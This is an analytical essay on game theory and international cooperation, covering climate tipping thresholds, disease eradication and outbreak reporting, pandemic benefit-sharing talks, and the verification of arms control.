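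Suppose each of the ten countries will lose 50 in a catastrophe unless they cut 100 units in total. If each cuts 10, each gets 50, as before. In the previous section, a country that went back to cutting one unit while the others still cut 10 gained 40.5. Now it would also trigger the catastrophe and lose 50, leaving it 9.5 worse off, so no country gains by cutting less while the others cut 10.

A known threshold makes restraint easier only if each country would lose more from the catastrophe than it saves by holding back on cuts. If each country stood to lose 20, the group would still do best to cut 100 units, but any one country would gain 20.5 by holding back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In Barrett's example of 20 countries and a threshold of 600 units, the group should prevent the catastrophe if each country would otherwise lose at least 50, but the countries will do so only if each would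 lose at least 420.5. No treaty helps when the loss falls between those two figures.

Even when the loss is large enough, the countries may fail to act. If the other nine cut only one unit each, the tenth can't prevent the catastrophe by cutting 10, so it cuts one unit too. The problem is now a stag hunt. Cutting 10 units instead of one costs a country 40.5 on balance whatever the others do, and saves it 50 only if the other nine also cut 10, so it is worth doing only if the country thinks the chance of that is more than 81%. If the catastrophe cost 200, a chance of just over 20% would be enough.

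A treaty can provide that confidence, and it can also put pressure on a country that leaves. The remaining nine could cut 89 units, so the country that left would have to cut the last 11 to prevent the catastrophe. That country would get 39.5 whether it cut the 11 units or let the catastrophe happen, compared with 50 as a member.

However, this assumes the nine commit first. If the outsider could commit first to cutting only one unit, the nine would do better to cut 11 each than to accept the catastrophe, and the outsider would get 99.5. Barrett assumes that treaty members commit first because international law binds them to what they sign. But a government whose parliament is known to oppose any deal may be just as firmly committed to doing little.

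### When the threshold is uncertain

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 95 and 105 units, with every value equally likely. To be certain of avoiding catastrophe, the ten countries must each cut 10.5 units. If one country cuts one unit less, it saves 10 in costs but loses 1 in ordinary climate benefits. It also raises the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 5. It therefore gains 4, and it would keep gaining by cutting less until it was down to six units. But if all ten did this, they would cut only 60 units in total, too few to prevent the catastrophe, and each would then do best to cut just one. Each would end up with −40.5, instead of the 49.9 it would have had if all ten had cut 10.5 units.

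The table shows how large each country's loss must be as the range widens.

| Threshold | Each must cut, to be certain of safety | Loss that makes this worthwhile for the group | Loss that stops any one country holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 100 | 10 | any | 40.5 |
| 95 to 105 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 95 |
| 90 to 110 | 11 | 2 | 200 |
| 80 to 120 | 12 | 8 | 440 |

Uncertainty about the threshold restores the incentive to free-ride, because a small shortfall then makes catastrophe only a little more likely instead of certain. For his 20 countries, Barrett reports that the loss needed to deter free-riding rises from 421 when the threshold is exactly 600 to 8,703 when it lies between 590 and 610. But his formula for each country's best cut gives a required loss of only 590 in the second case, so slight uncertainty probably has a much smaller effect than he reports. Even these examples are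 favourable to cooperation, because countries know what total cut would guarantee safety.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss from a catastrophe matters much less than uncertainty about the threshold. If the loss is equally likely to be 20 or 80, a country that goes by the average will act as if it were 50.

Real climate thresholds are very uncertain. Barrett cites evidence from past climates that the large polar ice sheets become unstable somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The world has already passed the lower figure. Governments adopted 2°C of warming as a danger line in 2009, but were discussing 1.5°C a year later. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, point out that scientists have not identified 2°C as the threshold. A government that slightly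 misses the target therefore has no reason to expect a sudden catastrophe.

### Experiments with a shared risk

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each member of a six-player group €40. In each of ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to each other. If the group collected €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it did not, they lost everything with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the experiment.

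Players who shared the cost equally would each keep €20. If nobody contributed, they would keep an average of €4 at the 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Only the 90% risk therefore gave them a clear financial reason to reach the target. Half of the groups facing that risk succeeded, and hardly any of the groups facing lower risks did. Barrett thinks so many groups failed at 90% mainly because the players couldn't communicate.

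Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested the effects of communication and inequality in a similar game with 240 students and a 50% risk. A computer made everyone's contributions for the first three rounds. In the equal groups it took €2 a round from each player. In the unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" had €28 left and the "rich" had €40 when players began choosing for themselves. Some groups could make non-binding pledges, once before the free rounds and once during them.

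| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups of each kind, chance may explain part of these differences. If pledges had no effect, an improvement as large as the one from two groups to six would still occur about one time in twelve.

Early contributions by the rich players mattered a great deal. In the first free round they gave an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor players in the successful groups had each contributed about €20, while in the failed groups the poor had contributed €18.17 and the rich €12.83. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should give more in the free rounds.

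Poorer players sometimes make up for richer ones. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90% game with starting sums from €20 to €60 and reported that the poor contributed disproportionately. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) reported the same pattern. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), messages helped cooperative players persevere when their group fell behind, but had no effect on committed free-riders.

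In a 2012 experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups still cooperated when they didn't know how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to make cooperation collapse. They divided 500 students into groups of ten, who bought chips for a common pool. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

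The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version, so a group could not reach it with cheap chips alone. An expensive chip cost its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it paid back. If the threshold lay within a range of ten chips, buying one more reduced the risk by ten percentage points, which was worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range was 20 chips, buying one more was worth only €0.75. By this calculation, cooperation should fail once the range is wider than 15.8 chips.

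| Threshold, in chips | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | none | 18% |

The results changed roughly where the theory predicted. The other six groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the three widest ranges, players gave more than purely self-interested players would, but nearly always too little to reduce the risk.

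Other experiments suggest that an uncertain threshold weakens cooperation, although Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that an uncertain threshold is still better than none. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) notes that studies disagree about whether it helps players to know the odds. People who depend on a shared resource may behave differently from students. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (2020), Rocha, Schill and colleagues ran a fishing game with 256 Colombian fishers, and those facing thresholds continued to cooperate on average.

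The experiments isolate the effect of a threshold well, but they are weak evidence about how often governments would succeed. The groups had six or ten members, the stakes were a few dozen euros, and the players were accountable to nobody. A government has to persuade voters and industries to accept the cost, and may leave office long before the catastrophe would occur.

### Would an early warning help?

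Some natural systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, where they shift abruptly into a different state. Scientists hope to use such signs to narrow the uncertainty about where the tipping point lies. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether narrowing it would help groups that had started out with a very uncertain threshold.

In the experiment, 240 people played a ten-round game like Milinski's in groups of six. Each player had $40 and would lose 90% of whatever was left if the group missed the threshold. One set of groups knew the exact threshold. The rest were told at the start only that it lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some of these groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Learning the narrower range increased cooperation and reduced the chance of catastrophe, though not reliably,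 while learning the wider one did not have this effect.

These groups still had half the game left to catch up. A real warning might come too late for that, and Barrett and Dannenberg note that the methods can miss a real tipping point or predict one that doesn't exist.

### How the threat of tipping affects membership

The danger of a tipping point could even make a coalition smaller. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* divides the world into 12 regions and finds that stable coalitions shrink as the world warms. In the main version of its model, tipping is impossible below 2°C of warming. Above that, it can happen in any year and doubles the damage from warming. Its probability rises with temperature and is about 0.35% a year at 2.5°C. There is no known point at which tipping must occur, so no region can be sure that leaving the coalition would cause it.

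Members also get some economic benefits from belonging, such as shared technology. At first the coalition includes every region. India leaves in about 2046, when warming reaches 2°C and tipping becomes possible. Members respond to the danger by making deeper cuts, which makes it more attractive to stay outside and benefit from them. Lower membership raises emissions more than the deeper cuts reduce them, so the threat of tipping raises total emissions. In the simulation, tipping occurs in 2060, and a group of other Asian countries leaves afterward. The United States, the EU, Japan and the other rich countries stay throughout.

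In the model, payments between members support a larger and longer-lasting coalition as warming approaches 2°C than would exist without them, but make little difference at low temperatures. The payments follow a rule based on the Shapley value, which gives each member a share reflecting how much it adds to the coalition's total payoff, averaged over all the orders in which members could join. Most climate agreements have no enforceable payments of this kind.

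Penalties can also keep all 12 regions in the coalition, but the penalty needed rises with temperature. It jumps when tipping becomes possible and again when tipping occurs.

Which regions leave, and when, depends heavily on the model's assumptions. For example, if damage rises more steeply with temperature, the EU leaves and later rejoins. The model also leaves out the growth of clean energy, so a region that cuts emissions always gives up some production. If clean energy keeps getting cheaper, countries may have less reason to leave than they do in the model.

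## Disease control: eradication, outbreak reporting and sharing

Epidemiologists can estimate what share of people must be immune to stop a disease from spreading, whereas nobody knows exactly where the climate's tipping points lie. The share depends on R0, the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. For polio, R0 is about 6. If 80% of people are immune, each case infects an average of 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 others and the outbreak grows, but if 85% are immune, each case infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. The critical immunity level is 1 − 1/R0, which is 83% for polio. For measles, which spreads much more easily, an R0 of 15 would put it at 93%.

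The vaccination rate usually has to be higher than this, because vaccines fail in some people. If a polio vaccine protects 90% of those who receive it, 93% of people must be vaccinated for 83% to be immune. Polio can also spread locally when national immunity is above the threshold. If 90% of a country's people are immune but only 60% are in one district, each case in that district would infect an average of 2.4 others.

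A country eliminates a disease when it stops transmission within its borders. Eradication means that every country has done so, which makes it a weakest-link problem. Barrett notes in *Global Disease Eradication* that Botswana eliminated smallpox, but the disease was then reintroduced from South Africa. The weakest link can be smaller than a country. In 2003 leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano suspended polio vaccination over rumours that the vaccine caused sterility, and the virus spread to countries as far away as Yemen and Indonesia.

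### Why the last country may need paying

Eradicating a disease lets countries stop vaccinating against it, which ordinary control does not. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, argues that countries therefore do best either to eradicate a disease or to settle for a fairly low level of control. A country that keeps immunity just below the critical level pays nearly the full cost of elimination every year and can never stop vaccinating.

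Whether a country does its part to eliminate a disease depends on what it gains itself. Suppose that elimination costs each of ten countries 30. The table shows three possibilities for how much elimination adds to a country's own benefits.

| Added benefit if the disease persists elsewhere | Added benefit if all the others have eliminated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | Each country eliminates it without waiting for the others |
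| 10 | 60 | Each country eliminates it only if it expects the others to |
| 10 | 20 | The last country does not eliminate it |

The second case is a stag hunt, and the third can be a prisoner's dilemma. The last country may refuse even when all ten would be better off with the disease gone. It has already gained from the others' efforts, since fewer infections now arrive from abroad, and it doesn't count what they would save by ending vaccination. If each of the other nine would save 1 a year for ever, that is worth about 33 to each today at a 3% discount rate. The last country is only 10 short, so any one of the nine could pay the difference and still gain about 23.

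Rich countries have much less reason to pay for ordinary disease control abroad. Once a rich country has eliminated measles at home and protected itself against imported cases, helping a poor country reduce its cases is essentially aid. The rich country gets a large return only if the disease disappears everywhere.

### Smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease was still killing 1.5 to 2 million people a year in developing countries. Rich countries had already eliminated it but were still vaccinating in case it returned. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

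Barrett puts the benefit of eradication at about $1.35 billion a year, against roughly $100 million of international funding over the whole campaign. At a 3% discount rate, the benefit is worth $45 billion, or 450 times the cost. Including the roughly $200 million that the affected countries spent lowers the ratio to about 150, but few public investments have come close to either ratio.

Eradicating smallpox saved the United States alone about $150 million a year on vaccination, worth $5 billion in total. The savings were fifty times the entire international cost of eradication, so the country would have gained even by paying for all of it. India gained about as much, mainly from avoided infections. It had already tried to eliminate the disease but failed because it lacked technical and managerial expertise, so it needed help more than an incentive.

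The campaign was nearly always short of money, although on these figures free-riding should not have been a problem. The WHO's members approved the campaign's initial budget by only two votes. In the first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash, according to D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign. Sweden and others eventually made up the shortfall.

Barrett suggests that the United States held back partly because it hoped others would contribute and thought the countries that shared the benefit should share the cost. The savings were also spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied hard for them. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) concluded that success was not inevitable. A government may not pay for something even when it would profit from it.

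### Polio

The campaign against polio began in 1988 and has reduced cases of the wild virus by more than 99%. The wild virus is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which together reported 52 cases in 2025 and had passed that total by early December 2026. Afghanistan had 42 cases by late October, twice as many as in all of 2025 (VOA, *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan*, 2026). Pakistan had 12 by 4 December, down from 31 in 2025 (Arab News, *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive*, 2026).

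Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan health officials blame the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. They may be partly right, but infections in Pakistan were falling at the time. VOA points to the Taliban's ban on house-to-house vaccination in September 2024, after which families had to take their children to mosques and other fixed sites. Memish and Ahmed (2026), in *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed*, describe a father who travelled for an hour to have his son vaccinated, and say that coverage in Afghanistan remains too low for eradication. In Pakistan, militants have killed vaccinators and the police who guard them.

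Neither obstacle looks much like free-riding, and more money would not directly remove either. Payment can persuade a government to pursue elimination if it finds the effort too expensive, but it can't by itself get vaccinators into a district that armed groups control.

Elsewhere, however, money is short. *World Polio Day* (Ake, 2026) reports that vaccination rounds needed to stop an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no funding. Britain, long one of the campaign's main supporters, decided in 2026 to end its direct contribution (Levin, 2026, *World Polio Day*). In *The fight against polio is almost won*, Cooper, a British member of parliament who opposes the cut, cites a warning that polio could again paralyse up to 200,000 children a year if the effort lapsed. Private donors have paid much of the cost. At a meeting in Abu Dhabi in December 2025, the Gates Foundation pledged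 $1.2 billion of the $1.9 billion promised.

As long as polio survives in two countries, all the others have to keep vaccinating. In 2004 Barrett quoted an estimate that stopping would save the world $1.5 billion a year, including $230 million for the United States. By that estimate, each year of delay costs far more than carrying out the missing vaccination rounds would.

But countries may not be able to stop vaccinating against polio so easily. The oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can occasionally regain its strength and spread. If one country keeps using it after others have stopped vaccinating, unprotected children in those other countries could be infected, so countries need to stop using it together. They tried this for one of the three types of poliovirus in April 2016, when about 150 countries withdrew that part of the vaccine within two weeks. Outbreaks of vaccine-derived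 virus grew afterwards, because children born since then had no immunity to that type.

*An economic analysis of poliovirus risk management policy options for 2013–2052* (Duintjer Tebbens, Pallansch and colleagues, 2015) compared the options in a simulation. Continuing to use the oral vaccine after eradicating the wild virus led to high costs, many cases or both, while stopping made at least one outbreak very likely. A newer oral vaccine is less likely to cause outbreaks, and many countries have added or switched to an injected vaccine that cannot cause polio. But countries that keep using the injected vaccine indefinitely will not get the full saving Barrett described.

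Some experts had given up on eradication long before. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* describes a 2006 critique in *Science* that proposed folding the campaign into ordinary immunisation once there were fewer than 500 cases a year. Barrett's argument suggests this would be a bad choice, since countries would pay for very high immunity forever without eradicating the disease. But his argument assumes that eradication is possible, which the critics doubted. The campaign has since eliminated polio from India and Nigeria, which many thought it could not do, though it is more than twenty years past its original deadline.

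### Who gives the warning

The first country to detect a new outbreak can give others time to prepare by reporting it, but it often loses money as a result. When cholera reached Peru in 1991, other countries restricted imports of Peruvian seafood and tourists stayed away, at an estimated cost of $770 million. China did not tell the WHO about the outbreak later named SARS until February 2003, about three months after it began.

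In *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, Laxminarayan and Malani (2006) used game theory to study this choice, and observed that disclosure depended on countries' self-interest because the legal requirements were weak. Suppose reporting an outbreak costs a country 20 in lost trade and tourism. If it stays silent, there is a 50% chance that the outbreak fades unnoticed. Otherwise the news gets out, and the country loses 30 because its partners no longer trust it. Silence costs 15 on average, which is less than the cost of reporting, so the country says nothing, although a warning might be worth 10 to each of nine other countries.

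The country would report the outbreak if outsiders had an 80% chance of discovering it, because staying silent would then cost 24. It would also report if other countries limited their restrictions so that reporting cost only 10, or if they paid it more than 5 in compensation. But a country can avoid the choice by not testing for new diseases, since it then has nothing to report.

The International Health Regulations, which took effect in their current form in 2007 and bind nearly every state, use the first two of these remedies. A government must assess a suspicious event within 48 hours of learning about it. If the event could become an international emergency, the government must notify the WHO within another 24 hours. The WHO can act on unofficial reports, such as news stories or messages from doctors, and ask the government to confirm them. Failing to report is therefore riskier for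 a government than under the old rules, when the WHO relied on official notifications.

The regulations are also meant to reduce the harm a country suffers when it reports an outbreak. Restrictions on travel and trade must be based on scientific evidence and go no further than necessary. A country that refuses entry to travellers or goods must explain its reasons to the WHO. But the regulations provide no penalty for breaking these rules and no compensation for countries harmed by restrictions.

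Many governments have responded to outbreaks with travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not recommended. An independent panel that reviewed the WHO's response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa found that nearly a quarter of WHO member states had done so. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, most countries closed their borders to at least some travellers. A government can easily justify such measures to its voters, who see the protection and do not bear the cost to the country that reported the outbreak.

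South African scientists identified Omicron, a variant of the Covid-19 virus, through genetic sequencing, and the government reported it to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed their own restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in sequencing. Scientists there warned that losing flights could also cut off their supplies of testing chemicals.

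The bans came too late to keep Omicron out. Dutch laboratories later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. Britain lifted its ban in mid-December because the variant was already spreading at home. Travel restrictions can sometimes delay the spread of a disease, especially if they come early. One study estimated that the closure of Wuhan in January 2020 reduced the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% for several weeks. But the Omicron restrictions harmed South Africa and gave others little protection, and another government might have concluded that it was safer not to look for new variants.

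South Africa still reported, and most countries do most of the time, because their scientists want to publish and they may need foreign help. Other countries can also raise the alarm. Thailand confirmed the first Covid-19 case outside China on 13 January 2020, and would have alerted the world even if China had said nothing. One country's silence therefore delays the warning rather than preventing it. But if cases double every three days, a ten-day delay leaves about ten times as many to deal with. A new disease can start almost anywhere, so everyone may need a warning from a country that would hardly matter to a climate treaty.

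### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

Laboratories also need samples of a virus, or at least its genetic sequence, to make tests and vaccines. Since 1952 countries have sent flu viruses to a network of laboratories that the WHO coordinates. At the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more people there than anywhere else. It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine that Indonesia would have had to buy. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that countries should not have to give away their viruses and then be unable to afford the vaccines.

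Critics replied that Indonesia was putting everyone at risk, including its own people, by making it harder to track a dangerous virus. But Indonesia had little to bargain with except its samples, and a country that hands over a sample has nothing left to withhold when the vaccine arrives months later. A country's leverage is greatest at the start of an outbreak, when delay does the most harm, because laboratories can get samples elsewhere once the virus spreads.

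A bargain made in advance can avoid this. In 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Companies that receive the viruses sign contracts with the WHO promising benefits in return. A vaccine maker might agree to donate at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it produces or to reserve some at an affordable price. Companies that use the WHO's network of flu laboratories also pay half of its running costs. Their half came to about $28 million a year when the framework began.

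The framework covers only pandemic flu, so it did not apply to Covid-19. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and companies used it to develop vaccines within a year. Rich countries ordered enough to vaccinate their populations several times over. COVAX, a programme set up to buy vaccines for the whole world, planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million. Its largest supplier was in India, which halted vaccine exports that spring to fight its own epidemic. By the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

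Unlike a warning or a genetic sequence, a vaccine dose can be used by only one person, so rich countries were competing for a scarce good more than free-riding on a public one. They had some interest in vaccinating people abroad, since less infection there means fewer new variants, but not enough to put foreigners ahead of their own voters. Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries in the first year if each had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people.

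### The Pandemic Agreement

On 20 May 2025 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which would extend the same kind of bargain to other diseases. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that and offer the rest at affordable prices, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026).

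The members left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, which they were meant to finish by May 2026. They missed that deadline and extended it by a year. Nine rounds of talks had not produced a text by mid-November 2026, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, and three more rounds are due between January and March 2027. No country can sign the agreement until the members adopt the annex.

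The main dispute is over which commitment comes first. Wealthier countries generally want scientists everywhere to have quick and easy access to genetic data, as they did in January 2020. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that lower-income countries want firm guarantees of vaccines in return. Some propose a database open only to users who register and sign a contract with the WHO. In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), which was written for an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands.

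Both sides have reason to worry, because a closed database could slow research when days matter and an open one lets companies use the data without promising anything in return. Contracts could bind the companies, but a government can still stop them from delivering, as India's export ban shows. The bargain therefore also depends on the governments of vaccine-producing countries.

The Pandemic Agreement's rules for entry into force do not ensure that those governments take part. The agreement will take effect once any 60 countries have ratified it, whereas the Kyoto Protocol required ratification by countries that accounted for most of the industrial world's emissions. Sixty countries without a major vaccine industry could therefore bring the Pandemic Agreement into force. They would then have promised to share samples without securing many doses in return, unless foreign companies voluntarily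 signed contracts.

Suppose the world could make 10 billion doses of a pandemic vaccine in a year. If every manufacturer took part, the 20% target would give the WHO 2 billion doses to distribute. If countries producing half of the doses stayed out and kept their companies out, the WHO would get 1 billion. Each missing manufacturer reduces the WHO's supply in proportion to its size. A country with no vaccine industry wouldn't reduce that supply by staying out, but it could delay the other countries' response by crucial weeks if an outbreak began there and it withheld samples of the virus.

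### After the United States left the WHO

The United States withdrew from the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. In early 2025 it had left the Pandemic Agreement talks, and it rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, which added a higher level of alert for pandemics.

The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, giving about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023, roughly a sixth of the organisation's income. In May 2025 the remaining members agreed to raise their dues by 20%, and China promised an extra $500 million over five years. This did not fill the gap, and the WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and cut its staff by more than a fifth.

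Disease surveillance was particularly exposed because parts of it depended on a single donor. The United States alone had funded a worldwide network of more than 700 laboratories that test for measles and rubella, for about $8 million a year. American government laboratories also analyse flu viruses from many countries to help choose the strains for each season's vaccine. Other countries could fairly easily afford to fund the measles network, but the expertise would take much longer to replace.

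The United States can still read the WHO's public outbreak reports without paying for them, so it is free-riding. But it has given up some of its access to the confidential information that governments share before an outbreak becomes public, and its population is at greater risk if weaker surveillance abroad misses a new disease. Nobody can say how much slower warnings have become, because there is usually no way to tell how much sooner a better-funded network would have found an outbreak that was detected late.

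## Arms limits between rivals: inspection and breakout

A state that keeps to an arms limit while its rival secretly cheats can end up worse off than with no treaty, which is seldom true of a climate agreement. A government considering an arms treaty therefore worries about being left open to attack or threats, as well as about free-riding.

Suppose two rivals each get 3 if both keep to a limit and 1 if they race. If one cheats undetected, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. A state that sees a one-in-four chance of its rival cheating undetected can expect 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from complying, the same as from racing. If being cheated could mean losing a war, and the state valued that outcome at −17, a one-in-ten chance would be enough to make complying no better than racing.

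### How likely cheating must be to fail

Suppose that if one side discovers the other cheating, the agreement ends and both go back to racing, which gives each side 1. If the probability of discovery is *p*, the cheat gets an average of 5 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 5 − 4*p*. Complying gives 3, so it is at least as good as cheating when *p* is at least one half. With these payoffs, inspectors can miss nearly half of all violations and still deter cheating.

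The required probability of detection depends on how tempting cheating is. If a secret lead were worth 9 instead of 5, inspectors would have to catch three quarters of violations. If it were worth only 2.5, nobody would cheat even without inspections. A government can't be sure how much its rival would value a lead, so it will probably want more inspection than its best guess requires.

Violators also have to face consequences when they are caught. If inspectors catch 80% of violations but the other side responds to only half of those, a cheat faces a 40% chance of punishment, which is too low to deter cheating. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped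 (NIPP, 2026).

### Time to respond

Detection may also come too late. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance past an agreed limit, meant to gain a lead before others can respond. The response window is the time a state has to respond before that lead becomes decisive.

For example, suppose a secret programme takes 24 months to produce a decisive lead and the rival needs 12 months to match it. The rival must discover the programme within its first 12 months. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it each month, they have a 72% chance of finding it in time. If the programme takes only 18 months, they have six months to find it and the chance drops to 47%, just below the one half needed. If it takes 12 months, the rival can match it in time only by discovering it immediately.

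A state can make up for weak inspection by being able to respond quickly. If the rival could match the 18-month programme in six months, inspectors would again have 12 months to find it. But the spare factories and stored weapons that allow a quick response would also allow a quick breakout, so the other side may see them as a threat.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Arms limits could save both sides a great deal of money, yet states rarely agree on them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating alone can't explain this, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who see enough to catch a violation may also learn which sites to bomb or how weak the state's forces are, so the state has to worry that the other side will use this information against it.

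With the payoffs above, keeping the agreement is worth 3 to the inspecting side, which needs at least a 50% chance of catching a violation.

| Monitoring | Chance of catching a violation | What the inspecting side would get by exploiting what it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 1 |
| Inspectors at one factory gate | 60% | 2 |
| Inspectors anywhere at any time | 95% | 4 |

Satellites catch too little cheating to deter it. Unlimited inspections catch nearly all of it, but the inspecting side would do better to attack or race than to keep the agreement, so the inspected state would refuse them. Only inspections at the factory gate satisfy both sides. If these inspections revealed enough to be worth 3.5, no agreement would be possible.

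Coe and Vaynman's model also shows why weapons that a state can build quickly need closer monitoring. Suppose a secret effort to build one costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success in a given period, and that success is worth 30 even after the agreement collapses. The expected gain is 2. If discovery would lose the state benefits worth 5, the chance of discovery must be at least 40% to deter it. Completing the weapon would reveal 10% of efforts anyway, so monitors must catch a third of the other 90%. If the chance of success were 20%, the expected gain would be 5, and monitors would have to catch every unfinished effort.

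Monitoring has to be stricter for a total ban on nuclear weapons than for a high limit. Ten hidden warheads would make little difference between two countries that had a thousand each, but would give one side a nuclear monopoly if both had promised to have none.

Coe and Vaynman tested their argument against historical records. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to investigate it. But the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

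During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes agreed to limit kinds of weapons they had earlier failed to limit. A proposed freeze on nuclear missiles failed in 1964. By the time the SALT I talks ended in 1972, satellites had made missile silos easy to count, and the two countries agreed to limits. Talks on medium-range missiles failed between 1980 and 1983, when Washington proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The treaty signed in 1987 allowed inspectors to monitor one missile factory in each country, using a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

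Monitoring improved between these negotiations, but the military balance and the Soviet leadership also changed. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1964 but had caught up by 1972, so a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of talks on medium-range missiles. Soviet records show that leaders reconsidered the risks of inspection and concluded that the military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence, but a less reform-minded government might not have reconsidered those risks.

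Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases matter, but not how much of that spending better inspections could have prevented.

They also argue that the response window doesn't matter if monitoring is perfect. A state that discovers a breakout immediately can respond at least as well as it could have without an agreement, and both sides have saved money in the meantime. This argument assumes that the agreement doesn't slow the response. A state that stops building a weapon may lose the factories and skilled workers it would need to start again. In 1938, after years of building few battleships, Britain had to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia.

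### A ban without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The United States had little temptation to cheat, since it had already given up its own programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and didn't want to encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap alternative.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines, did much of the work. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected otherwise, but outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to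 Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Biological weapons programs are harder to inspect than missile silos because equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and the evidence may be gone within days. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and they had no way to check under the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not reliably catch violators and could expose companies' secrets and its own defensive research, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

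The Soviet programme did not give Moscow a decisive lead, because an opponent with nuclear weapons could still retaliate. The United States could therefore accept a ban without verification, which it might not have done for weapons that mattered more to its defence.

### Five navies and one exit
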